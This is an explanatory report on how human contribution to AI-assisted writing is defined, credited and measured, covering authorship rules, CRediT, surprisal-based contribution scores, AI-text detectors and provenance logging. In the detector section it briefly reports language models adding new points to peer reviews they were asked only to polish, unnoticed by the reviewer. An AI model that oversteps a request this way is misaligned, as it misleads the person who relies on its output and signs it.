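# Recording and verifying human contribution in work made with AI

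## What counts as human contribution, and who needs to know about it?

People now make essays, research papers, news stories and official reports with AI, and the finished product rarely shows who did what. A *mixed work* is a text, image or other product that comes partly from people and partly from AI. *Human contribution* means whatever a person added to it: ideas, direction, wording, checking, or the decision to release it. Schools, scientific journals, newsrooms, courts and government offices want to know what people contributed. They have written rules about it, tried software that records it, and argued over what the records prove. Much of the argument arises because people use one word for several different things.

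### A briefing note of 1,000 words

An analyst types a 120-word request into a chatbot, including three findings from the analyst's own research. The chatbot drafts a 1,000-word briefing note. The analyst rewrites 150 of those words, removing a false claim in the process, then signs the note and sends it to a minister.

The human share of the note depends on what is counted. The analyst wrote 15% of the words but supplied all three findings, made the only correction, and carries all of the responsibility, since nobody else signed. Including the 120 words of the analyst's request raises the human share of the words to 24% (270 of 1,120), although the minister never sees the request. A word count also gives the few words that dealt with the false claim the same weight as a change of adjective. A contribution score, meaning a single number for how much of a text comes from the person, has to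 use one of these counts or blend them.

In real chatbot conversations, the typical user is in much the same position as the analyst. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analysed 638 publicly shared conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Their method, CoTrace, uses a language model to break each conversation into a desired outcome and the smallest requirements that someone could check, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. It then traces each requirement back to the messages that introduced or prompted it. Users did 75–89% of the work of shaping the goals, and the models did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out.

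The models rarely set the overall aim, but their share grew as the goals became more specific, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. They also influenced people indirectly. In a sample of 30 requirements that users had introduced, Kim and colleagues found that 60% of the time the model's influence came through a draft or other work that the user then reacted to. These figures need some care, because a language model did the labelling (a manual check put its accuracy above 90%) and people who publish their chats may not be typical. Still, the pattern fits the briefing note, where the analyst chose the three findings but the model chose which one the minister reads first.

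### Five kinds of contribution

| Kind | What it covers | In the briefing note |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Findings, thesis, question | The analyst supplied all three findings |
| Direction | Purpose, scope, order, what to keep or drop | The analyst set the task; the model chose the order and emphasis |
| Wording | The sentences themselves | 850 words from the model, 150 from the analyst |
| Checking | Comparing claims with sources, correcting | The analyst removed one false claim; how many others the analyst checked is unknown |
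| Approval | The decision to release the work | The analyst alone |

A person can contribute a lot in one row and nothing in another. Kim and colleagues describe a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from the AI, and another who dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and has the model write the text. The first student contributed the wording, and the second contributed the idea and direction.

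Mathematicians have the same problem with proofs. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) argues against the labels "human-proved" and "AI-proved", because a largely AI-generated argument may depend on one crucial human step, and a human proof may depend on one lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one) from an AI. It recommends attributing the components separately wherever people can still tell them apart. It also maintains that a person who verifies an argument doesn't change its origin. Likewise, if the analyst had checked all 1,000 words of the briefing note against the sources, the note would be more reliable, but 850 of its words would still be the model's.

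Some researchers want writers to declare each kind on its own scale. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes six scales: how far editing changed the text, how the text came into being, how thoroughly anyone reviewed it, why the writer used AI, who controlled the process, and whether an outsider could reconstruct it. The review scale runs from E0 (none) through E2 (a person reviewed parts) and E3 (a person reviewed everything) to E4 (independent or multi-stage validation). The briefing note rates E3 if the analyst read all of it with care and E2 if the analyst skimmed, but the minister cannot tell which from the page. Xexéo concedes that writers who cannot reliably separate neighbouring levels will produce false precision. The scheme gives honest writers a useful vocabulary, but it cannot detect false declarations.

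People also give more credit for some kinds of contribution than for others. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a text with a colleague or an AI system, and to rate how much authorship credit that partner deserved, from −3 (none) to +3 (sole author). Credit averaged −1.03 for contributions of content, such as new ideas, and −1.94 for contributions of form, such as grammar or tone. Respondents also tended to give an AI less credit than a person for the same work. For example, a colleague who narrowed the scope of a text earned secondary authorship, while an AI that did so earned only an acknowledgement.

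Two of their results apply to the analyst's case. A partner who turned notes into cohesive writing, as the model did with the three findings, earned equal authorship on average, while a partner who checked facts earned an acknowledgement. A minister about to act on the note would probably give more credit for checking the facts than for the writing.

### Contribution, authorship and accountability

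Authorship is a status that a journal, a court or a profession gives to some contributors. Accountability is the duty to answer for faults found in the work. The size of a person's contribution does not by itself determine whether they are an author or are accountable for the work.

Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) write in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* that "credit entails accountability and accountability entails credit", and they use this rule to explain familiar abuses. An honorary author, who did none of the work, takes credit without being able to answer for it. A ghost author did some of the work but is not named, so nobody can ask them about errors or conflicts of interest. Every journal in their survey that had a policy on listing AI tools as authors prohibited it, on the ground that a tool cannot be accountable. The principle is less settled in universities.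 Of 145 US research universities with authorship guidelines online in September 2024, 61 explicitly connected credit with accountability.

Outside science, credit and responsibility are less closely linked. A speechwriter gets no public credit and the politician answers for the speech, and people generally accept this. Government documents mostly follow the same custom, so a rule that works for journals needs some adjustment before it can apply to a briefing note.

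*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay about software that tries to detect AI writing, is a scientific example of mixed work. Schnell asked GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could identify an AI-written essay with certainty. The model linked the question to statistical decision theory, proposed structures and titles, found candidate literature and wrote portions of early drafts. Schnell chose the problem and the examples, checked the literature, corrected the mathematics, rewrote most sections and accepted full responsibility. He compares the model to computer algebra software, which can do an essential calculation without becoming an author, and concludes that "mixed provenance need not imply mixed accountability".

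Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, are less comfortable with this. They distinguish procedural ownership, where a person prompted, reviewed and accepted the text, from substantive authorship, where the person could defend it under challenge. Someone can have procedural ownership without realising that they lack substantive authorship. They cite research by Zindulka and colleagues in which workers often could not remember whether a passage had come from them or from the AI, especially when the two had alternated. For a workshop in October 2026, they designed an exercise in which groups receive a report, its drafts and a full log of the AI interactions, and have to say who first had the central idea and who should be held responsible if the main claim is wrong. They expected that the log would not settle either question. Because they also wrote the materials, the exercise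 illustrates their argument but does not test it.

Both positions can be right about the analyst. The signature makes the analyst answerable, but an analyst who left the findings in the model's order without thinking about it may not be able to explain to the minister why the second matters more than the third. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a similar gap in peer review as "responsibility without ownership" and argues that accountability should concentrate on the judgments that need a clear human owner. That seems sensible, since minor choices such as punctuation don't need one.

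### The records people ask for

A *disclosure statement* is the maker's own account of how they used AI. An *attestation* is a signed statement by a named person that they reviewed the work and take responsibility for it. A *provenance record* is stored information about where all or part of a work came from and how it changed. A *process record* is a provenance record created while the work is being made, such as an edit history or a log of prompts or keystrokes. Some writing software now keeps one automatically.

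For the briefing note, a line reading "drafted with AI assistance" would be a disclosure statement. A signature under the words "I have reviewed this note and answer for its contents" would be an attestation. An entry in the ministry's files with the model's name and the date would be a provenance record, and the saved chat with its tracked changes would be a process record. Only the saved chat would show a third person that the findings came from the analyst and the false claim came from the model.

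Scientific papers often include both a disclosure of AI use and an attestation. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation as treatment for delirium*, a clinical pilot study, states that its authors used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for proofreading and language editing, and that they reviewed all AI-assisted content and take full responsibility. The second statement serves as an attestation, although it speaks for the whole group and not for one named reviewer. Stronger technology does not remove the need to trust the maker. Schnell points out that a valid cryptographic signature on a provenance record does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete.

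### CRediT, a list written for people

Science has had a standard vocabulary for dividing up contributions, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), since 2015. Its 14 roles, defined in *CRediT role descriptors* by the US standards organisation NISO, are conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. NISO states that the list describes what individuals did and does not determine authorship. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 848,841 papers from 2024 used CRediT, or 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers with full text in the Dimensions database.

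CRediT's designers had human contributors in mind. The analyst could claim conceptualization and validation, but the role of writing the original draft would go either to nobody or, wrongly, to the analyst. Similarly, the delirium study lists people under every CRediT role and mentions Claude, which edited the language, only in a separate AI statement. CRediT's definition of reviewing and editing limits that role to members of the original research group.

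Two papers propose ways to fill the gap. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers declare standard categories of AI contribution, such as hypothesis suggestion, data analysis or code generation, and name the person responsible for verifying each one. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) criticizes CRediT for describing roles without giving a method for working out from the record which decisions came from whom. It proposes a short report, drawn from the log of a finished collaboration, with separate columns for the human's and the AI's contributions. Hosseini and colleagues, who help to run CRediT, agree that the roles need updating, partly because of AI. But the list is still on version 1.0. They say the resources for a revision are not available, and they worry that too many roles would make the list harder to use across disciplines.

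### Who asks, and what they want to know

A teacher who receives the briefing note as coursework wants to know whether the student learned anything. The 15% figure is little help in judging that. It is much more useful to know whether the three findings came from the student's own reading and whether the student understands them. The teacher may also want to know whether the student kept to the rules. Schnell treats this as a separate matter, since a student can be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help.

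Editors and readers care most about checking because they want to know whether they can trust the text. The correction in the briefing note reassures them that the analyst checked the draft, but it also shows that the draft contained errors.

Courts and citizens ask who is responsible for a document. If a minister cuts a benefit because of a note, the people who lose money need a named official who can explain the decision and get it changed, more than they need to know whether a person or an AI wrote the sentences.

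Copyright offices ask what a person created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) limits protection of AI output to cases where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Creatively changing or arranging the output can meet this test, but prompts alone cannot. The analyst's 150 words may therefore qualify, as may any sentences from the request that remain recognisable in the note. The findings do not qualify, although they are the analyst's most valuable contribution, because copyright protects expression and not facts or ideas.

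In the case of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office protected the human-selected text and arrangement but refused protection for the AI-generated images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that an AI system cannot hold copyright. By contrast, He and colleagues note that British law protects computer-generated works and assigns them to whoever made the necessary arrangements, and that two Chinese court decisions have allowed protection for AI-generated content.

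Because of this test, American software firms whose engineers let AI write much of the code are unsure how much of it they own. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that these firms have begun to document what each engineer contributed.

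## Can the human share be measured from the finished work?

The software firms that document each engineer's contribution collect evidence as the work goes on. Teachers, editors and ministers usually have only the finished text and, at best, the prompt behind it. Researchers have tried to calculate the human share from these alone. One method, published in July 2026, did very well in its own tests. Three months later, another team used it to rate one set of articles twice and got 85% human one time and 15% the other.

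### A score based on surprise

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from how well a language model can predict a text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a token with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 0.7, and a token with a one-in-a-thousand chance has a surprisal of 6.9. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

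Xie and colleagues calculate this sum twice for the same text. The first time, the model sees no prompt. The second time, it sees what the person typed. If the prompt already held much of what the text contains, the text becomes easier to guess and the sum falls. The contribution score is the fraction by which it falls:

score = 1 − (surprisal of the text with the prompt ÷ surprisal of the text without the prompt)

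If a text has a surprisal of 100 without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, which Xie and colleagues interpret as 60% of the text's information coming from the person. When someone pastes in a finished draft and asks for better grammar, the output is highly predictable from the prompt, so the score is close to 1. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, a request to retell a supplied story in the second person scored 0.93, while a request for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 0.16.

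The calculation requires the model's probabilities, which services such as ChatGPT do not release. Xie and colleagues therefore tried open models (Llama-3 and Mixtral) as stand-ins on texts written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scores were still in the expected order.

The main test used 2,000 texts from each of four fields (news, research abstracts, patent abstracts and poems). Models wrote new versions, either by polishing the complete human text or by working from a summary, a title or a subject of a few words. Scores fell in that order, from the most human input to the least. Three annotators then judged which text in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution. The ranking by score matched the majority view in 95.93% of the pairs.

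Xie and colleagues calculated the 96% only from pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements were among pairs with a gap below 0.2. The figure therefore covers the easy comparisons, but people mostly want a number for the hard ones, such as two students who both supplied an outline.

It is also a test of ranking, and a good ranking does not show that a score of 0.6 means a 60% human contribution. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) repeated the exercise with Llama-3.1-8B on 30 of the news items. Polished drafts averaged 0.85, articles written from a summary 0.71, from a title 0.54 and from only a subject 0.49. Subjects in the news collection are about four words long, and few teachers would agree that a student who typed four words had contributed half of a news article.

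The score also changes with factors other than the person's contribution. A longer article from the same title scores lower, because the model had to supply more of it. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, also lowers the score. Two people who typed the same request can therefore get different scores if their settings differ. Both effects follow from the definition, and Xie and colleagues count them as signs that the measure works.

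When the prompt is unavailable, as it often is, Xie and colleagues estimate the least that a person must have supplied. They can only estimate a minimum, because any text could come from someone who pasted in a complete draft and asked the model to repeat it. They assume that a plausible prompt would have made the text fairly predictable, with an average surprisal of at most 0.55 per token for Llama-3, a ceiling they set using the model's answers to 2,500 real prompts. To get the estimate, they divide 0.55 by the text's average surprisal per token without a prompt, then subtract the result from 1. A text that averages 1.1 therefore gets 0.5. A text that averages less than 0.55 gets a negative number, which they interpret to mean that the model could have written it with almost no help. This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs.

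### One article, two scores

The score treats whatever prompt is on record as the person's contribution. Amin and colleagues tested what happens to the score when the recorded prompt changes but the text stays the same. Seven language models, with 3.8 billion to 753 billion parameters, wrote articles from the titles of 300 news items. The full prompts also contained a few arbitrary reference codes unrelated to the story, and most of these codes ended up in the articles. Amin and colleagues scored every article twice, once with the full prompt and once with only the visible request for an article on that title.

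Hiding the codes from the evaluator cut the average score by 51 to 84 points out of 100, depending on the model, and the score fell for 2,097 of the 2,100 articles. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the articles averaged 85% human with the full prompt and 15% with only the visible request. Repeating the test with 600 research abstracts gave drops of 66 to 78 points.

Different people hold different records of the same conversation. The company that runs a chatbot can log everything that reaches the model, while a teacher sees at most what the student typed. Both could correctly calculate a score for the same essay and still reach opposite conclusions about the student.

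The codes matter this much because, as Amin and colleagues prove, the score of a text is a weighted average of the scores of its parts, with each part weighted by its share of the total surprisal. For example, an article might have a main text with a surprisal of 400 and a score of 0.40, followed by a list of codes with a surprisal of 100. The list scores 0.95 on its own because the prompt contains the codes. The whole article then scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, although the list adds nothing to the story.

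Fluent prose from a model has a surprisal of about 1 per token. An arbitrary code has several times that because nobody can guess it, so a prompt that contains the code gets a lot of credit for making a nearly impossible string nearly certain. An important point in ordinary words cannot get as much credit, because the model was already fairly likely to produce those words. If the analyst's request for the briefing note had included a file number, that number might have received more credit per word than any of the three findings. The version that needs no prompt has a related fault. It gives random characters an estimated human contribution above 0.9, because their surprisal averages about 6 per token.

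People can also inflate such scores on purpose.

Filtering out codes and numbers would not solve the problem. Names, quotations, technical terms and real measurements are also hard to guess and easy to copy, so a filter would remove genuine contributions along with the noise. In a laboratory protocol, an identifier may be what the person contributed. Amin and colleagues recommend publishing the credit for each passage, so that readers can check whether the credit went to the passages that matter.

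Xie and colleagues had warned that their measure of information is not a measure of creativity or originality. Their validation could not show how much this matters because, in their test texts, people who supplied more information had also contributed more substance, so a measure of either one would have passed. Amin and colleagues separated the two. Their experiment covers only English, and each model scored its own articles, which may exaggerate the effect. But the drop was 50 points or more on unchanged text, so the effect would probably still be large after allowing for exaggeration.

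### What a transcript leaves open

A better formula would still have to account for where the prompt came from. Two people could hand in identical texts with identical transcripts, even though the first worked out the claims herself before asking the model to write them up, and the second pasted in claims from another chatbot. If the first person's contribution is 0.6 and the second's is 0, a formula that uses only the text and transcript will be wrong for at least one of them, because it gives both the same score.

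Any method that uses only the transcript must give both people the same estimate, *e*. The true shares are 0.6 for the first person and 0 for the second, so the two errors add up to at least 0.6, and one of them must be at least 0.3. An estimate of 0.3 is wrong by 0.3 for both people.

Amin and colleagues prove the general result that the worst-case error is at least half the distance between the highest and lowest contributions that fit the evidence, even if the estimate is randomized. The more a transcript seems to prove, the further off the estimate can be. A more capable model could learn which kind of history is more common, but it could not determine which one occurred in a particular case.

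A likelihood score can overstate the human share even when no one cheats. The recorded prompt includes templates, retrieved documents and hidden instructions from the software, and the score counts them as the person's contribution. Kim and colleagues also found that users often react to the model's earlier drafts, so even in ordinary conversation it is harder to separate the person's contribution from the model's.

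A contribution of exactly 0 may be unrealistic, because even the second person chose what to paste. If the lowest plausible contribution is 0.2, the range is narrower and the unavoidable error falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Evidence that rules out some of the possible histories, such as a process record, lowers the error in the same way.

### Detectors and mixed text

A detector is software that estimates from the finished text alone whether AI wrote it. Some open detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model, which is also the basis of the contribution score. Pangram and GPTZero, two leading commercial detectors, are trained on large collections of human texts paired with AI counterparts. Both can label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human".

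Both detectors make few mistakes on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, both correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. With no errors in 200, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. A larger study, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), tested both on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to a US master's programme, about half of them from before ChatGPT could have played a real part. GPTZero labelled 0.1–0.3% of those early essays "AI" with high confidence.

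The error rate rises when "Mixed" labels count too. Pangram labelled 1.4–2.8% of the early essays either "AI" or "Mixed". Each applicant wrote five essays, so a larger share of applicants had at least one essay flagged, 6.3% in 2020 and 11.9% in 2022. An office that treated every such label as suspicious would have suspected these applicants, nearly all of them wrongly.

Detectors have improved a great deal. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero falsely flagged international applicants more often. Schnell also explains that no detector can be perfect, because a person and a machine could produce the same text. When human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest possible average error is half the overlap between the two kinds of writing.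 If the overlap is 10%, even the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time.

The harder cases are texts that a person and an AI produced together. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026) started from 3,499 peer reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had language models produce versions with different amounts of AI help. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026) did something similar with published research abstracts. The peer-review rows below come from the first paper and the abstract rows from the second.

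| Text | Pangram flags as AI | GPTZero flags as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review, human | 0% | 1.0% |
| Peer review, human, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Peer review, expanded by AI from a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Peer review, written by AI from the paper | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Abstract from 2013–15, human | 0% | 0% |
| Abstract from 2013–15, refined by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Abstract written by AI from a 2013–15 article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

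Pangram flagged 3.1% of the AI-polished human reviews tested by Saha and colleagues, and 64.4% of the AI-polished human abstracts tested by Karr and colleagues. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Karr and colleagues counted every score of 0.5 or more as a flag, whereas Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI". The polishing also differed. Saha and colleagues told the models to improve grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content, and they discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original. Karr and colleagues asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes. An error rate for AI-polished text is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the polishing.

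Even a 3% error rate is high for a conference that lets reviewers polish their reviews with AI. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had more than 75,000 reviews, so 3% could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of the same reviews that way. If a conference banned AI completely, whether most of these reviewers were accused of breaking the rule would depend on which detector it used.

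Some flags that look like errors have caught content that the AI added. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper to the polishing request or left out the instruction to preserve content, the models often added new points to the review. Pangram flagged about 20% of mixed reviews of this kind. A reviewer who had asked only for polishing might not notice the additions.

In the reviews expanded from key points, the person's notes averaged 163 words and the finished reviews averaged 679. The person supplied the criticisms, and the model wrote most of the sentences. The label "AI" is therefore reasonable for the wording but misleading for the ideas. Karr and colleagues similarly conclude from their abstracts that the scores pick up traces of a model in the wording but cannot show how much of the analysis is the author's.

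Human editing also affects the scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing. The same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Some writers also use software made to disguise AI text. Karr and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of AI-made abstracts were still flagged after being disguised this way, so they were flagged less often than honestly polished abstracts. Saha and colleagues, however, found that Pangram still labelled 92.8% of disguised AI reviews "AI" or "Mixed".

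Longer documents give a detector more evidence. Pangram splits a long text into sections and labels each one. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, for substantial AI use, measured by the share of sections flagged. If each section of an honestly polished paper had a 3% chance of a false flag and the errors were independent, a ten-section paper would have half its sections flagged about five times in a million. Saha and colleagues accept this reasoning but note that an author's style may trigger the same error in many sections, which would make the real risk higher. They have no data on whether this happens.

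### How much did the AI edit?

A label with three values cannot express a share, so some researchers study texts that AI has edited to different degrees. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested how well a new detector could distinguish fully AI-generated texts from 936 human drafts and from versions of those drafts that an AI had changed by increasing amounts. It measured this by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random fully AI-generated text as more AI-like than a random text from the other group, where 50% is guessing. AUROC was 93.5% for untouched drafts, 88.1% when the AI had changed 20–40% of the draft, and 77.7% at 60–80%.

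Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark …*, built a longer sequence from each of 15,722 human documents. AI models edited a growing share of the sentences, from 0% to 100% over nine versions, each made from the one before. Texts in the middle of the sequence were often harder to judge than those at either end. When Claude Haiku labelled individual sentences in student essays, its accuracy was 91.2% on the untouched version, 62.9% on the half-edited one and 75.2% when AI had edited three quarters of the sentences.

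News articles did not follow this pattern. Their accuracy kept falling, to 27.3% for the fully edited version, because the model classified most edited sentences as human. The half-edited version was also the only one in which the AI was asked to shorten sentences, so the dip in the middle may be partly due to the kind of edit.

*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the fraction of words that an AI changed and how heavily it changed them, then multiplies the two. An AI that lightly retouches half the words (0.5 × 0.2) gets the same total, 0.1, as one that completely rewrites a tenth of them (0.1 × 1.0), so reporting both factors is necessary to tell these cases apart. The software was trained on pairs of original and edited texts but needs only the edited text to make an estimate. It distinguishes edited words from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.885, and it sorts whole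 texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) When a person edited an AI text, the estimated amount of AI editing fell, as it should.

Even so, its estimates correlated only loosely (0.58) with the amount of polishing that researchers had requested in a separate collection. Word-level detectors also cannot find deletions, because a deleted word leaves nothing in the text to label. They miss the contribution of a person who improves an AI draft by cutting a false claim, as the analyst did in the briefing note.

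In *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025), Guo, Dou and colleagues trained a model to estimate how much humans were involved in simulated academic writing. It reached an F1 score of 0.94, while all the existing detectors they examined failed at the task. This result is encouraging, but in a simulation researchers know how each text was produced and can choose which kinds of collaboration to include.

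### Who supplied the insight?

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, tried to detect who had an idea instead of who typed it. They built a dataset, InsightTrace, from 4,057 scientific papers and 12,660 human peer reviews from before 2022. Models from three companies polished the human reviews, expanded three to five human-written criticisms into full reviews, and wrote reviews from the paper alone.

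GPT-4o then judged the insight in each AI-written sentence of the polished and expanded reviews. It labelled the insight human if the sentence's point followed fully from what the person had supplied, hybrid if it followed partly, and AI otherwise. In the reviews that GPT-4o had expanded, the insight was human in 26.8% of sentences, hybrid in 68.8% and AI in 4.5%. Most sentences mixed human and AI insight, so it is doubtful that such a review can be divided cleanly between the two.

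Zou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these labels from the sentence, its neighbours and the paper. It reached F1 scores of 92–94 out of 100 on the original test sentences. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the AI-written sentences as short, plain statements, removing most of the stylistic clues, the scores dropped to 66–68. The strongest detector they compared it with fell from 86–90 to 55–67. Much of the classifier's original performance therefore came from recognising style rather than ideas.

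Even 66–68 may be too high. Zou and colleagues did not alter the sentences that people had written, so style could still reveal which ones they were. The classifier also relied heavily on neighbouring sentences. It did as well when the real neighbours were replaced with ones from an unrelated review that had the same label, but its performance fell from 92 to 32 when the neighbours had a different label. It often attributes the idea in a sentence to whoever had the idea in the previous one. It scored only 53 when the real neighbours came from different contributors, which happens often in a document where a person and a model take turns.

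Human and AI ideas in the dataset did differ in a way that does not depend on style. Among human insights, 28.0% drew on outside knowledge, such as earlier research, and 28.9% on the reviewer's own judgement, compared with 2.7% and 11.1% of AI insights. Another 44.5% of AI insights were generic remarks that needed no access to the paper, and 38.6% repeated something the paper already stated. Only about 3% of each group's insights required reasoning from the paper's evidence.

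Zou and colleagues conclude that style is easy to rewrite, while signs of where an idea came from are harder to remove. That is plausible, but the result may not last. The models worked from the paper and the prompt, which may partly explain why their insights lacked outside knowledge. A model that searched the literature first might look much more human by this test. In addition, 39.9% of the human insights were also generic or already in the paper, so such a remark is poor evidence that a person did not think of it.

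### Averages where the workflow is known

The limit that Amin and colleagues describe concerns the worst case for a single document. They accept that average estimates can be accurate where people's way of working is stable and known. Suppose a publisher produces 1,000 product descriptions a month. It checks the full records of a sample and finds that in 90% of cases the writer's own notes went into the prompt, for a contribution of 0.6, and in 10% the notes came from another model, for a contribution of 0. The average is 0.54, which the publisher can use to plan next month's work if habits don't change. For any single description, that figure is off by either 0.06 or 0.54, and the publisher cannot tell which.

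Schnell's arithmetic shows that the chance a flagged essay is AI-written depends heavily on how many essays in the group are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI essays and clears 95% of human ones. If only 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written. If half the essays are AI-written, the chance is 95%. The percentage a detector shows a teacher may not account for this difference.

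An average can also mislead when nobody knows how people worked. Pangram's maker announced that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this is probably too high, since Pangram gave the same label to more than 90% of the reviews that an AI had expanded from a person's own criticisms. An unknown part of the 21% may come from reviewers who read the paper, found its faults and had a model write them up.

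Isley and colleagues had stronger evidence, because they could use the early essays to measure how often GPTZero was wrong about this kind of applicant and question. In 2025 it labelled 29.4% of the essays "AI", and 56% of applicants had submitted at least one such essay, even though the programme prohibited AI. An error rate of 0.3% or less cannot explain a rise of that size. The results still do not show how many applicants had no ideas of their own, because GPTZero's "AI" label includes human drafts that an AI has rewritten. They were enough for the programme to overhaul its admissions process.

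## What can a record of how the work was made show?

The master's programme could tell from the detectors' results that AI use had risen, but not what any one applicant had done. To know that, it would have needed a record made during the writing. Such records differ a good deal in who makes them and what they leave out, and most cover the machine's work better than the person's.

### Entities, activities and agents

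The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for such records, called PROV, on 30 April 2013. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that works on metadata, the format is deliberately neutral between fields, so a genetics laboratory and a newsroom can both use it. W3C's *PROV-DM*, which defines the model, distinguishes entities (things such as a file), activities (what people or programs do with them) and agents (whoever or whatever bears responsibility). A record links these together. An activity uses some entities and generates others, one entity derives from another, and one agent can act on behalf of another. For the analyst's briefing note, the record might look like this:

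| Activity | Uses | Generates | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Three findings | Request of 120 words | Analyst |
| Draft | Request | Draft of 1,000 words | Model, on behalf of the analyst |
| Edit | Draft | Note with 150 words rewritten | Analyst |
| Sign-off | Edited note | Signed note | Analyst |

A reader can follow the links from the signed note back through the edited note, the draft and the request to the three findings. In PROV, the model can count as an agent, although journals hold that a tool cannot be accountable for anything. Here the words "on behalf of" remove most of the conflict, because someone who delegates work keeps responsibility for it.

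The record contains little detail about what happened during each activity. Xexéo points out that PROV has no categories to distinguish a spelling correction from help with the argument. The editing row would look the same if the analyst had changed 150 adjectives and left the false claim in.

PROV is also only a format, and somebody has to fill it in. If the analyst does so from memory, the result is a disclosure statement in a more structured form. In memory research also cited in Xiao's *Who Asked for This?* (2026), Zindulka and colleagues found that after a week people had lost track of what had come from AI.

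### Software that logs each request

Xiao's solution is Reactant, an open-source plug-in for AI agents that edit files directly, such as Claude Code and Codex. The writer types an instruction, such as "edit: shorten", into the draft beside the passage it concerns. Before the agent starts, the software compares the file with the last version it saved and labels any difference "unbound", meaning it was made outside the tool. The agent then edits a copy and submits a list of the words it added, the words it deleted, and the old words it turned into new ones. The software accepts the list only if applying it to the old text reproduces the new text exactly. It then stores the request, both versions and the list.

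The list is necessary because comparing two versions of a text does not show how one became the other. An agent that corrects "recieved" produces the same sentence as one that deletes the word and writes "received". Xiao calls a list that passes the check "verified", but this means only that the list is consistent with both versions. The record still relies on the agent's account of which word became which, and it does not establish that the agent understood the request or wrote anything true.

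Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it. Clicking on "faster" in the introduction's phrase "faster editing" shows the request that produced it, which was to leave out another paper's name and explain how the point agrees with earlier findings. The passage came from a series of requests to set out three advantages, cite a system, replace that citation with the original publication, and finally reframe the claim. These requests record, in Xiao's own words, how Xiao directed the writing, and none of this is visible in the finished text.

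The introduction's full history has 62 saved versions. One is the starting text, 38 come from requests to an agent, and 23 are unbound, meaning they have no recorded explanation. An unbound version could contain a paragraph that a person wrote carefully between two requests, or one pasted in from a chatbot in another window. Much of the human writing would be in these unbound versions.

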